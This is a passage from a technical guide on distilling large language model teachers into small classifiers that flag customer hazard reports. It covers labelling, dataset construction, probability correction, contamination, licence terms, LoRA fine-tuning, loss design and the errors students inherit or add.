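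Deliberate searches can find rare cases in the logs. Kumar and colleagues linked ads with similar images and landing pages in a network, then spread the label "offensive" from known examples to their neighbours. People labelled several thousand of the resulting borderline cases to train the teacher, and the teacher labelled millions for the student. In a live experiment, the student cut the number of offensive pairs shown by more than 80% compared with an older model, at the same false-alarm rate. The older model had no teacher, so we can't tell from this result how much the search contributed. A similar search starting from "the plug is smoking" might find "the plug has gone black".

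Training examples can also come from messages on which models disagree or one model is unsure. According to Google, InstaLILY AI plans to send low-confidence live queries to Gemini for labels and retrain its models every week. Selecting only low-confidence queries misses the errors that the small model makes with confidence, so the training set also needs some randomly chosen messages.

### A few hundred expert labels on confusing cases

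Krause and Chang tested how far careful selection can reduce the number of labels needed. A language model first labelled a large collection of ads as, for example, clickbait or harmless. The researchers grouped similar ads within each label and looked for overlaps between the groups. They then asked experts to label pairs of ads from these overlaps that were close neighbours but had different labels. If there were too many pairs, they favoured those that covered more of the collection. They used some of the expert labels to retrain the model and the rest to test it, and repeated the cycle until the model stopped improving, after five or six rounds.

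They compared models trained this way with models trained on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. The scores are kappas against the experts:

| Model and task | About 100,000 crowd labels | 250–450 expert labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.8 billion parameters, easier task | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, easier task | 0.36 | 0.56 |
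| 3.25 billion parameters, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The larger model improved a lot with a few hundred labels. The smaller one only matched its earlier performance, but with far fewer labels. Both models remained well below the level of agreement among the experts, which was 0.81 on the easier task and 0.78 on the harder one. The "10,000x" in the title refers to larger models in production. In this experiment, the reduction in labels was roughly 200- to 400-fold.

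The experiment also changed several things at once. The crowd workers' labels were much worse, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.41 against the experts, and only about 5% of their examples were positive, compared with about 40% of the experts' examples. The selection of confusing pairs may therefore explain only part of the gain. Krause and Chang report that the method reliably beats crowd labels only when the experts' kappa is above 0.8. For the hazard student, it would make sense to have staff review confusing pairs and use the results both to improve the teacher's prompt and to correct labels in the training set.

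### How DecisionBank was built

DecisionBank, the training set that Geuter and colleagues released with their models, combines several of these sources. Its 261,561 questions are meant for general decision models, but a team with one narrow question can build its own training set the same way.

| Source | Questions | Target answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 79 public tasks and some custom questions, from an earlier open project | 163,732 | half dataset label, half teacher |
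| Four public datasets with the votes of several people | 9,168 | half votes, half teacher |
| Questions written by language models | 60,219 | teacher |
| Questions written by computer code | 28,442 | exact answer or probability |

The teacher, Qwen3.8-27B, reasoned about each question twice, and the researchers averaged the two results. In the first two rows, they then averaged the teacher's probability with the label or the votes. If an employee had mistakenly tagged the kettle message "no hazard" and the teacher gave a 0.93 probability of a hazard, the combined target would be 0.465. Averaging reduces the effect of the mistaken tag but doesn't correct it, and it reduces the effect of a correct tag just as much when the teacher is wrong. Messages with targets near 0.5 are therefore good ones for staff to review.

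The researchers filtered the 60,219 generated questions by having the model answer the questions it had written. The model first wrote each case to fit an intended answer, without reasoning. It then answered the case with reasoning, and the researchers kept the case only if this answer matched the intended one. This removes cases that the model wrote badly, such as a hazard report that describes no danger. It also removes some good cases that are too hard for the model, and it can't detect a misunderstanding that the model has in both steps.

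Geuter and colleagues found that mixing in teacher labels helped, but the evidence is weak. When they removed about 50,000 model-labelled questions from an earlier version of the data, their largest model's score fell by 1.9 points, which is less than the margin of error of 2.2.

### How extra hazards shift the probabilities

In a random sample of 10,000 messages, the teacher would flag 95 of the 100 or so hazards, along with 99 harmless messages. The student would have only 194 examples labeled "hazard" to learn from, and more than half of those labels would be wrong.

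To find more hazards, the company can run the teacher on 200,000 messages and have staff check only the 3,880 it flags, of which 1,900 are real hazards. Staff would have to read about 190,000 random messages to find as many. The teacher will miss 100 hazards, which stay in the data labelled as harmless. The company can look for these with its keyword rule, records of returns and injuries, and searches for similar messages.

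Copying the 100 known hazards many times is easier but less useful. Kumar and colleagues found that such oversampling helped only slightly and often amplified errors in the few positive labels.

Adding hazards to the training set, whether copied or newly found, also distorts the student's probabilities. Suppose 1,000 messages mention smoke, the student can't otherwise tell them apart, and 100 of them report a hazard. The correct probability of a hazard is 10% for each message. If half the training set is hazards, each hazard counts 99 times as much relative to a harmless message as it does in real traffic. The student then trains on the equivalent of 9,900 hazards and 900 harmless messages, and learns a probability of 92%.

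The correction works on odds, the probability of a hazard divided by the probability of no hazard. If π is the real share of hazards and π′ their share in the training set, then

real odds = student's odds × [π / (1 − π)] ÷ [π′ / (1 − π′)]

With π = 0.01 and π′ = 0.5, this means dividing the student's odds by 99, so an output of 0.93 corresponds to a real probability of 12%.

The formula holds only if the extra hazards resemble ordinary ones. If the company found most of them by searching for "smoke", the student will give that word too much weight, and no single correction factor can fix that. Soft labels reduce the distortion because the lamp message keeps its target of 0.55 however often it appears, but the student still averages over messages it can't distinguish. The company should set aside a random sample of labelled messages, with hazards at their natural rate of 1%, to check and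 adjust the probabilities after training.

### Keeping test messages out of the training set

A student's test score will be too high if the test set contains messages that closely match ones in its training set. This can happen when a customer writes three times about the same kettle, each reply quoting the message before it, and the messages are divided between the two sets. The safest procedure is to split the data before copying hazard messages or generating variations, and to keep all messages from one customer or incident in the same set. Test messages must not appear as examples in the teacher's prompt either.

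Searches for shared wording can find overlap that remains after the split. Allahyar and colleagues looked for duplicates, near-duplicates and shared eight-word sequences, and dropped 3,222 of 377,942 questions. Geuter and colleagues removed model-written questions that shared at least two eight-word sequences with a test question, but note that this could have missed paraphrases.

Training and test sets can also be related without sharing any text. The code that generated 28,442 of DecisionBank's questions also generated 599 of the 2,352 questions in the researchers' own benchmark, with different random settings. When they trained their largest model without the 28,442 questions, its benchmark score fell by 1.8 points, so part of its 9.4-point gain from training probably came from practice on the same kinds of question. The teacher was also one of three models that checked most of the benchmark's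 labels, so some of its errors may count as correct answers there. Kumar and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by evaluating their student with a larger model of a different design from the teacher, though both were versions of Gemini.

### Private data and terms of use

Customer messages contain names, addresses and sometimes descriptions of injuries. Privacy law may require separate justifications for sending them to a provider for labelling and for keeping them for years as a training set. OpenAI's May 2025 Services Agreement makes customers responsible for having the rights to whatever they submit, and requires a separate addendum for health information protected under US law. OpenAI promises not to use the data to improve its services unless the customer agrees.

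The company can lower the risk by replacing names, addresses and order numbers with placeholders before it labels anything. It then has to do the same to live messages, or the student will receive inputs unlike those it was trained on.

Providers also restrict what customers may do with the answers. The Services Agreement prohibits using outputs to develop models that compete with OpenAI's products, "except for a Permitted Exception". OpenAI's older *Business terms* allowed customers to train models that mainly classify or organise data, as long as they didn't distribute or sell them. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, add no further rule and refer to the Services Agreement. If the exception still has its older meaning, the company may use a hazard student internally but not sell it to other retailers. It should check the definition in its own contract. Selling a general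 decision model would be riskier still, because OpenAI now sells that service itself.

Anthropic's Commercial Terms, as quoted by the tracking site ConductAtlas, prohibit customers from using its services to build a competing product, "including to train competing AI models", without Anthropic's approval. Its K12 terms, for schools, contain the same clause. The clause has no explicit exception for classifiers, so a cautious company would ask for written approval even for a private filter for hazard reports, which hardly competes with Claude.

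Open-weight teachers usually come with fewer restrictions. Many, including many Qwen models, are released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't restrict the use of outputs. Other licences attach conditions. For example, Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 permits training on its outputs, but anyone who distributes the resulting model must put "Llama" at the start of its name. Terms can change between versions of the same model family, so the licence that applies is the one supplied with the exact model. The company can also run an open-weight teacher on its own hardware and avoid sending the messages to an outside provider, which may justify accepting slightly worse labels.

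## Training the student

Most of the students described here start as open-weight language models that can already read a message and choose an answer. Training adjusts their probabilities to match the labels. Scoring a model before this training shows how much it needs to improve.

### The untrained baseline

As in the experiment by Deußer and colleagues, each option gets a letter, and the prompt stops where the answer would begin. At that position the network has condensed the prompt into a list of numbers (5,120 of them in Qwen3.8-27B), from which its output layer computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. An answer readout keeps only the scores z₁, …, z_K of the K option letters and turns them into probabilities with a function called softmax:

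p_k = exp(z_k / T) / [exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)]

The temperature T is 1 unless the developer changes it. If the letter for "hazard" scores 8.6 on the kettle message and the letter for "no hazard" scores 6.0, the probability of a hazard is 0.93. A temperature of 2 halves the gap between the scores, which lowers the probability to 0.79 but doesn't change the answer.

Geuter and colleagues tested this readout on OpenDecisions, their own benchmark, which averages calibration and accuracy (after a correction for guessing) into one score. Without any training, Gemma-4-31B scored 79.6, almost level with Jev at 80.1. With T left at 1, Gemma scored only 72.9 because its raw probabilities were far too confident.

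The baseline depends heavily on the starting model. Developers usually release a language model in two versions, a base version that only continues text and a version trained further to follow instructions. With the same plain prompt, the base version of Gemma scored 64.0 and the instruction-following version 78.9. Fine-tuning raised the base version only to 70.3, which did not close the gap. The model's size matters just as much. On seven public sets of decisions, Qwen3.5 models that had not been fine-tuned answered 48.9% correctly with 0.8 billion parameters, 76.8% with 4 billion and 86.5% with 27 billion.

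The model should also read all the options in one prompt. *LLM-as-Jev* (Li and Wagle, 2026) reports that an untrained 4-billion-parameter model that did so answered 81.4% of JevBench's 231 public questions correctly. A system that used the same underlying model but scored each option separately got 76.2%, probably because many questions require comparing the options. Li and Wagle number the options instead of lettering them, which allows more than 26 options but adds one to three short steps.

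### What fine-tuning changes

During training, the software runs a batch of labelled messages through the network, measures how far the probabilities are from the labels, and slightly adjusts the network's weights, or parameters, to reduce the difference. It repeats this hundreds or thousands of times.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in a model, which takes a lot of memory when the model is large. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. Most of the weights are in large tables. For a table of 4,096 rows by 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers. LoRA with a rank of 32 learns two thin tables, 4,096 by 32 and 32 by 4,096, and adds their product to the original. The two thin tables contain 262,144 numbers in total, 1.6% as many. After training, the developer can merge the correction into the original table,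 so the student runs as fast as the model it came from.

Geuter and colleagues used LoRA on DecisionBank, their training set, and also learned a correction to the output layer's weights for the option letters. They trained each model three times and averaged the weights of the three runs. This raised Gemma's score from 79.6 to 89.0. To find out which part of the recipe produced the gain, they trained the parts separately, using an earlier and weaker version of the recipe:

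| What they trained | Score on OpenDecisions |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 79.6 |
| Output correction only | 78.9 |
| LoRA only | 84.9 |
| Both | 84.4 |

LoRA accounts for the whole improvement in this comparison. Ranks from 16 to 128 gave nearly identical scores, so a small correction is enough. The researchers attribute most of the final recipe's gain over the earlier version to better training questions and longer training. They reached Jev's level without reinforcement learning, the kind of training that TypeSafe credits for Jev.

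The gain from 79.6 to 89.0 is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers built the benchmark and used it to choose some of their training settings. Their results on the seven public sets are a useful check:

| Starting model | OpenDecisions score, before → after | Accuracy on public sets, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.6 → 89.0 | 88.4% → 88.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.0 → 86.8 | 88.3% → 89.4% |
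| Gemma-4-12B | 75.4 → 85.0 | 87.8% → 86.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.6 → 79.3 | 76.8% → 85.0% |

The last column gives a set of 56 questions the same weight as one of 7,800, so small changes in it mean little. On the largest set alone, training added 0.4 to 1.2 points for the three larger models and 5.5 for the smallest. Training a large model on many kinds of question seems to improve its probabilities and its handling of certain puzzles (such as counting) more than its general accuracy, whereas a small model improves on all three.

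Li and Wagle found an even larger difference between model sizes on a narrow task. They trained two models mainly to recognise what a user wants, and tested them on the 77 categories of Banking77. Training raised the accuracy of the model with 0.6 billion parameters from 22.2% to 64.0%, and that of the model with 4 billion from 69.0% to 76.7%. The small model was still less accurate after training than the larger one had been before it. The larger model also got worse at other tasks, losing 6.5 points on JevBench and 4.0 on a test of general knowledge. These losses don't matter if the student will only be used to find hazard reports.

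Longer training can improve accuracy while making calibration worse. For Gemma-4-31B, accuracy on OpenDecisions kept rising up to 2,400 training steps, but calibration was best at 1,500 and then declined. A team that plans to use the probabilities should save copies of the student during training and compare their accuracy and calibration on messages held back for this purpose.

### Three designs for a student

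A student can be a small encoder, a language model with an answer readout, or a small add-on to a large model that stays unchanged.

| Design | What training adjusts | Typical size | Good fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encoder with a classification head | usually every weight | well under 1 billion parameters | one fixed question, very high volume |
| Language model with an answer readout | a LoRA correction, or every weight | 0.6 to 31 billion | changing questions, or harder judgements |
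| Head on a frozen model | the head only | a head of 1 to 5 million on a model of several billion | a company that already runs the large model |

An encoder is a network built to read text rather than write it. The best-known example is BERT, whose design Roitman places first among the families of decision model. The encoder produces a summary of the whole input. A classification head, which is a single small layer with one output per answer, then turns the summary into probabilities.

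Encoders perform well for their size. Allahyar and colleagues trained the smallest GLiDE model, an encoder with 0.39 billion parameters, to match the probabilities of their 27-billion-parameter model. It scored 33.8 on the Hugging Face Decision Index, a public ranking with hidden test questions, while a GLiDE language model almost twice its size scored 36.4. Both scored far below the large model's 73.4, but the index covers many kinds of question, so a low score is weak evidence of how well a student trained for only one kind would do.

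Panchal (2026), in *FunDM*, took the third route with Qwen3-8B. The student runs only the first 24 of the model's 36 layers, with their weights frozen. A small head then scores each option using the network's internal numbers at the end of each option and at the answer position. Panchal trained the head to match the probability distribution that the full model gave for the same question, and so needed no correct answers for 38,067 training questions. Saving the full model's probabilities and internal numbers took about 16 minutes on one desktop machine, and fitting a head to them took less than 30 seconds.

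On eight multiple-choice benchmarks, the better of two heads averaged 75.0%, compared with 75.7% for the full model. Stopping earlier lowered the same design's average to 71.6% at 20 layers and 56.9% at 16. Panchal also trained heads on a narrower question, whether a coding agent's attempt at a task would pass hidden tests. The full model, used as a judge, picked a passing attempt for 74 of 100 tasks. The heads averaged 74.4 and 74.6, and picking at random would average 54.9.

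These results fit with Geuter and colleagues' finding that training only the output correction brought no gain. A head on a frozen model can extract the judgement the model already makes, using a third fewer layers, but it can't improve that judgement much. In preliminary tests, Duan and colleagues similarly found that training only the part of the output layer that scores the option labels barely changed accuracy, and that replacing it with a new, randomly initialised head lowered accuracy by several points.

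None of these projects compared an encoder with a language model on one narrow task using the same labels. The hazard company should run that comparison itself, since both students can learn from one training set. If the encoder finds as many hazards as a language model with a few billion parameters, the company has no reason to pay for the larger model.

### Removing the causal mask

Language models that generate text process it from left to right. At each word, a setting called the causal mask lets the network use earlier words but not later ones, which don't exist yet when the model is generating text. In "started smoking at the plug", the network processes "smoking" without access to "plug". Only positions from "plug" onward can combine the two words.

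A decision model has the whole prompt from the start, so it doesn't need a causal mask. Without the mask, the network can interpret the message in light of a question that comes after it, and compare the first option with the last. Encoders have no such mask, which may be why they do well for their size.

Developers can remove the mask from an existing language model, but the model can then no longer write text. It also needs more training before it can use the later words, because its original training didn't prepare it to do so. In Qwen3.8-27B, the change affects only 16 of the 64 layers. The other 48 carry a running summary from left to right, which reduces the computation needed for long inputs, and Allahyar and colleagues left them unchanged.

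Removing the mask probably helps, but only slightly. In a controlled comparison in *StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026), it helped at four of five model sizes, by up to 2.4 points. Repeated runs of the same training differed by 0.2 to 0.7 points. Geuter and colleagues found little effect, with a change of −0.2 ± 1.1 in the score for Gemma-4-31B. They kept the mask for that model and removed it for the other three.

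A narrow student that keeps its causal attention mask can get part of the advantage of removing it if the prompt puts the question before the message. If "Does this message report a physical hazard?" comes first, the network can use the question while it processes the message.

### The loss

The loss is the number that training tries to reduce. Allahyar and colleagues combine two goals in it, giving the correct answer a high probability and matching the teacher's distribution:

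L = −α log p(y) + (1 − α) KL(q‖p)

Here y is the correct answer, p is the student's distribution and q is the teacher's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q‖p), measures how far p is from q. It is the sum of q(k) · log(q(k)/p(k)) over all answers k, and is zero when the two distributions are the same. The weight α, set to 0.3, controls how much the correct answer counts relative to the teacher's distribution.

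Suppose a customer reports that a toaster's lever sticks, and the possible teams are product safety, returns and billing. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, the student gives 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the correct answer is product safety. With natural logarithms, the two parts are

0.3 × (−log 0.50) = 0.3 × 0.693 ≈ 0.208

0.7 × [0.70 log(0.70/0.50) + 0.25 log(0.25/0.30) + 0.05 log(0.05/0.20)] ≈ 0.7 × 0.121 ≈ 0.084

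so the loss is about 0.292.

A little algebra shows where this loss pulls the student. Its minimum lies at a weighted average of the correct answer, written as (1, 0, 0), and the teacher's distribution:

0.3 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.7 × (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) = (0.79, 0.175, 0.035)

Training therefore raises the student's probability for product safety from 0.50 towards 0.79, beyond the teacher's 0.70. The loss cannot fall below about 0.086, because no distribution can match both targets.

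Like the averaged labels in DecisionBank, this loss pulls the target away from a correct label when the teacher is wrong. If the teacher gives "the plug has gone black" a hazard probability of 0.10 and staff correct the label to "hazard", the combined target is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.37, so the student would learn not to flag the message at a cut-off of 0.5. The company should replace the teacher's distribution with the staff's label on messages that staff have checked. Messages that nobody has checked have no trusted label, so α should be 0 and the student should learn from the teacher alone.

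Other projects use variations on this loss. Geuter and colleagues minimise the cross-entropy, −Σ q(k) log p(k), which differs from the KL divergence only by an amount that doesn't depend on the student, so minimising either one trains the student in the same way. Duan and colleagues add a small penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities. For questions on an ordered scale, they also penalise the distance between the student's average score and the teacher's, because when the right answer is "at once", choosing "this week" is a worse mistake than choosing "today". Li and Wagle add penalties that keep the model able to write ordinary text, which a hazard student doesn't need to do.

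### Moving the reasoning into training

A teacher that reasons before it answers is slow, but it only has to reason once for each training question. The student learns to reproduce the resulting probabilities without training on the reasoning.

GLiDE's targets follow the rule that gave the lamp message its label of 0.70: reasoning counts for half, and only when the teacher's direct answer has a probability below 0.8. Allahyar and colleagues trained their main 27-billion-parameter model in four stages:

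1. They turned Qwen3.8-27B into a teacher. It first learned from about 6,400 pieces of written reasoning that had led to correct answers. It then reasoned about some 135,000 further questions and learned to give the resulting probabilities directly. The finished teacher can answer with or without reasoning.
2. They removed the causal mask, added a readout with room for 255 options, and trained the model on the distributions of several teachers, including the one from the first stage.
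3. They ran five short rounds of further training. After each round they averaged the new weights with those from before it, which keeps half of the round's changes and reduces the risk of losing earlier abilities.
4. They trained the model on 374,720 questions with pooled labels from several teachers. They did this twice with different random settings and averaged the two results.

On 22 October 2026 the resulting model ranked first of 225 on the Decision Index, with a score of 71.5. Drex Max, which has the same starting point, no mask and the same type of readout, scored 66.6. The five-point difference must come from the training, but it is unclear which part, because Drex Max's developers used different methods as well as different data.

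In a last round of training, the smaller students learned to match the large model's probabilities on 3.4 million questions. This raised scores on held-out questions by 2.4 points for the 0.8-billion-parameter GLiDE model and by 1.1 points for the 2-billion-parameter one. A company could do the same by first training a large hazard model, then using it to label far more messages than a reasoning teacher could.

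Duan and colleagues simplified the approach for their SII-Decision models by making each model its own teacher. The model reasons about a question twice. After each round of reasoning, the researchers read off the probability of each option, then average the two distributions. They then train the same model to give this average immediately, without reasoning. The method doesn't require correct answers or a stronger model, so any question with a list of options can be used for training.

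Trained on 39,279 such questions, the 27-billion-parameter version scored 79.2% on JEVal, compared with 78.4% for Jev. The original model scored 79.5% when it reasoned and 73.8% when it wrote an answer without reasoning. On newly written questions not used in training, the trained version scored about seven points higher than its untrained readout. LoRA and full fine-tuning gave results within a point of each other.

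Self-distillation can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. On a test of common misconceptions, the original model did much worse than Jev even with reasoning, and training lowered the student's accuracy. Self-distillation also helps small models less, because they are weaker teachers. With reasoning, Qwen3.5-4B scored 70.7% on JEVal, almost nine points below the 27-billion-parameter model. For a small hazard student, labels from a larger teacher are better.

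Training a model for fast answers can damage its ability to reason in writing. After decision training, a 4-billion-parameter model from Zhuang and colleagues wrote little or no reasoning on about 40% of the questions where they asked for it, and a 9-billion-parameter model kept writing until it hit the length limit on about 70%. They fixed most of this with further training. Geuter and colleagues avoid the problem by switching off the LoRA correction when they want reasoning, so that the original model writes it.

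### How much the comparisons prove

Allahyar and colleagues tested the parts of their second stage on 125,000 examples. Each row of the table changes one thing:

| Version | Development score | Accuracy on held-out questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher from stage 1, before conversion | 59.4 | not measured |
| Mask kept, correct answers as labels | 60.4 | 87.0% |
| Mask removed, correct answers as labels | 61.8 | 88.4% |
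| Mask removed, soft labels | 62.6 | 89.2% |
| Same, with 30% of examples reformatted | 62.2 | 88.7% |

The researchers trained each version only once, and they warn that each step is within the variation they would expect between runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the order of the examples and other chance details. They call the results indicative, although the steps look like steady progress up to the last row. The best-supported benefit of removing the mask may be that it makes the model less sensitive to the input's format. When the researchers changed the format, the model with the mask lost 1.25 points and the one without it lost only 0.22, though this too comes from single runs.

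Panchal's comparison of training targets is stronger, because it covers three seeds for each version. The figures are average accuracies on the eight benchmarks, with the standard deviation between seeds:

| Training target | Smaller head | Larger head |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 71.3% ± 1.6 | 73.4% ± 0.1 |
| Full model's top answer | 73.5% ± 0.6 | 74.0% ± 0.3 |
| Full model's probabilities | 74.7% ± 0.1 | 75.1% ± 0.2 |

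Training on soft labels beat training on the top answer alone by about one point, which was more than the variation between seeds. A difference this small is compatible with the earlier result from Geuter and colleagues, which had a margin of error of about two points. More surprisingly, correct answers were the worst targets, probably because a small head on a frozen model can't learn new facts. When the correct answer depends on medical knowledge the model lacks, the label only pushes the head towards accidental patterns. This may not happen with a student whose weights can all change and that is trained on a question as simple as the hazard one, so the result isn't a reason to ignore staff labels.

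Both sets of results suggest that a team should train each version at least three times, with different random seeds, before comparing them. If the versions differ no more than the seeds do, the team can choose the version that needs the least compute. The extra runs are also useful because averaging the weights of several runs from the same starting point often gives a slightly better student, without adding compute when it is used.

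### Training on written explanations

Before developers trained students on the probabilities a teacher assigns after reasoning, many trained them on the reasoning itself. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023), Hsieh and colleagues had a large language model write a rationale, a short explanation, along with each label. The student learned to predict the label and write the rationale as two separate tasks from the same input. After training, it only had to predict the label, so the rationales added no computation. Small students trained this way outperformed much larger models on several benchmarks and needed fewer training examples than students trained on labels alone.

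Later reasoning models also write explanations when answering, which makes them accurate but slow. In *Thinking with DistilQwen*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained students on reasoning from the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-R1. Their 7-billion-parameter student improved from 73.6% to 88.4% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, but it wrote about 6,600 tokens per problem, and about 1,200 even for simple school problems. Writing that much would defeat the purpose of a small, fast student that has to judge a million messages a month.

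A student that generates long texts learns from the teacher's texts, but in use it has to continue its own. Once it makes a mistake that the teacher would not have made, it is continuing a text unlike its training examples, and it may make more mistakes as a result. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student generate texts during training and the teacher score each token. This trains the student on texts that contain its own mistakes, but it requires running both models throughout training.

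A student that gives one answer per message hardly needs on-policy training. Its answers don't affect which messages customers send next, so the teacher can label all the messages in advance. The student's mistakes still matter for choosing which messages to label next, but that only requires labeling a new batch occasionally. On-policy training becomes worthwhile when one decision affects the next input, for example if the student chooses which question to ask the customer and then judges the reply.

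## What the student copies and what it loses

When a student gets a message wrong, the right fix depends on the cause. Staff can usually find the cause by checking how the teacher answered the same message and whether the training set contains similar ones.

| Error | How it shows | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copied | the teacher gives the same wrong answer | better labels |
| Added | the teacher is right, and the training set contains similar messages | a larger student or better training |
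| Uncovered | the teacher is right, but the training set contains nothing similar | more data of that type |

If the student misses the message "the plug has gone black", the error could belong in any row. It counts as copied if the teacher misses the message too. If the teacher flags the message, the error counts as added when the training set has fifty messages about blackened plugs, and as uncovered when it has none.

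What counts as similar enough is a matter of judgement. When staff can't decide, the company can train a larger student on the same labels, separately train the original student on extra messages of the failing type, and see which one stops making the error.

### When a student can beat its teacher

A student copies its teacher's consistent errors but can average out random ones. Suppose 100 customers report a smoking plug in slightly different words, and the teacher flags each message with a probability of 90%, at random. Another 100 customers report that a plug has gone black, and the teacher flags only 10% of those. All 200 messages report hazards. A student that can't tell the messages within a group apart learns a probability of 0.90 for the first group and 0.10 for the second. With a cut-off of 0.5, the results are:

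| Hazard reports | Teacher flags | Student flags |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 about a smoking plug | 90 | 100 |
| 100 about a blackened plug | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The student catches the ten smoking plugs that the teacher missed, but misses the ten blackened plugs that the teacher caught. The two therefore catch the same number of hazards, yet agree on only 180 of the 200 messages. A student does better than its teacher where the teacher is usually right and its errors are scattered, and worse where the teacher is usually wrong. A lower cut-off could recover the blackened plugs in this example, but if the teacher had missed all 100, the student would score them near zero and no cut-off would help.

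*Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) describes the same averaging in the teacher's own training. A teacher trained on noisy data smooths out some of the noise, so a student can do better with the teacher's outputs than with the original labels. But the student also learns any systematic errors in those outputs.

Adding more teacher models may not remove systematic errors, because language models tend to make the same ones. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), several models diagnosed pupils' errors in mathematics tutoring sessions. When a pupil had only made a procedural slip, 61% of the diagnoses from three of the models attributed it to a gap in understanding. Averaging their answers would have kept that bias. The hazard company therefore needs labels from its own staff to find and correct copied errors.

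### Errors the student adds

A student can fail to match a teacher no larger than itself, so its size may not explain all of its added errors. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers to copy teachers of identical design. Student and teacher agreed on more than 99% of new images of handwritten digits, but on less than 80% of new photographs in 100 categories, even after the researchers added artificial images to the training set. When the teacher was a group of five networks, the best of many training variations reached 86% agreement.

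Some of these students were more accurate than their teachers, which is possible only because they copied them imperfectly. A student that agrees less with its teacher can therefore be more accurate. But when the teacher was a group of networks, the student that matched it most closely always had the best-calibrated probabilities.

Stanton and colleagues traced most of the disagreement to the training process. One student matched its teacher on only 79% of the images it had trained on, and on 83% after about 17 times as much training. Agreement rose to nearly 100% when they started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights, with the teacher's share at least 37.5%. The student was therefore large enough to copy the teacher perfectly, but ordinary training didn't produce that copy.

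*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) later tested language models and also found only a weak correlation between how closely students matched their teachers and how well they performed. That study compared written responses, though, and two differently worded responses can both be correct. A hazard student has only two possible answers, so whenever it disagrees with its teacher, one of them is wrong.

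A student many times smaller than its teacher can still score much lower. The largest GLiDE model from Allahyar and colleagues scored 73.4 on the Decision Index, which covers many kinds of question. The versions with 9 billion and 2 billion parameters, which they trained to match it, scored 62.5 and 43.7.

Performance can also decline on narrow tasks. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, the larger teacher wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless prompts. A student with 66 million parameters flagged 10.3%, and two with about 4 million flagged roughly 20%. But another student, which writes its answer as text, flagged only 3.8%. Longer training and a different design are worth trying, as well as a larger model.

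### Rare and atypical cases

A student's average score can look fine while its added errors pile up in a few types of case. The classic evidence comes from two other ways of shrinking a network: pruning, which removes weights, and quantisation, which stores them less precisely. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, applied both to classifiers that sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They trained 30 models at each level of pruning and counted the categories whose accuracy changed significantly relative to the average:

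| Compression | Overall accuracy | Categories affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.7% | – |
| 50% of weights removed | 75.9% | 170 |
| 90% of weights removed | 72.6% | 637 |
| 8-bit quantisation | 76.5% | 119 |

Removing half the weights lowered overall accuracy by less than one point but affected a sixth of the categories. Some categories improved, though the average loss was far larger than the average gain.

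Hooker and colleagues also looked at images on which the pruned models' most common answer differed from the unpruned models'. These images were often hard, and the unpruned models got only 40% of them right. People who examined a sample judged that 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of other images. Some of the apparent damage was therefore disagreement about images with no clear answer.

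*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 follow-up by Hooker and others as evidence that compression amplifies errors on underrepresented groups of people. But it also cites studies in which moderate quantisation made models fairer.

Studies have produced conflicting results on whether compressed language models lose rare knowledge first. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) damaged eight models in seven ways, including pruning and quantisation. The less often a country and its capital appeared together in a large text collection, the sooner the models lost the fact. Wu and colleagues tested three models with 11 compression methods and found that, in proportion to what they had known before, the models lost more of the well-known facts than of the obscure ones.

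Wang and Bagci attribute the conflict to how each team defined "rare". They found that facts with rare answers were fragile, whereas the popularity of the question's subject made little difference. Studies that sort facts by how popular the subject is can therefore miss the pattern.

Neither result transfers directly to hazard reports, which are rare events that customers describe in common words. It is more relevant that compressed models kept the ability to choose among given answers longer than the ability to write one, which favours decision models. They also often gave high probabilities to answers that compression had made wrong, as Wu and colleagues found, so a high probability from a compressed student doesn't show that its answer is still correct.

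In Wang and Bagci's experiments, tasks failed earlier when the correct answer had only a small lead over the best wrong one. They measured the lead as the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, which is 2.6 for the kettle message (0.93 against 0.07) and 0.2 for the lamp (0.55 against 0.45). But the lead barely predicted which individual facts a model would lose, so the company can't assume that borderline messages will go wrong before clear-cut hazards do.

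All this evidence is indirect, because pruning and quantisation shrink a finished model. Distillation instead trains the student on new examples, which can include extra hazards. The evidence applies more directly if the company later quantises its student to make it faster. The company should then repeat its tests on rare cases, even if overall accuracy hasn't changed.

### Inputs the training set never covered

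Suppose the company starts selling power banks, and a customer writes that one "has puffed up like a pillow". A large teacher's training data probably included text about swollen batteries, and it flags the message. A student whose training examples covered only kettles, lamps and toasters may rely on words like "smoke" and "burn", and so miss it.

Kannangara and Dutta (2026) found in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* that the gap between students and teachers grows substantially on inputs unlike the training data. They blame shortcuts, features that correlate with the right answer in the training set but don't determine it. A student learns shortcuts from the training examples and also picks up the teacher's.

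Their remedy begins by having a language model rewrite each training example in several ways that change the style but not the correct answer. They then measure how much the teacher's answers differ between versions, as an average distance D, and give the example a weight of

w = exp(−D/τ)

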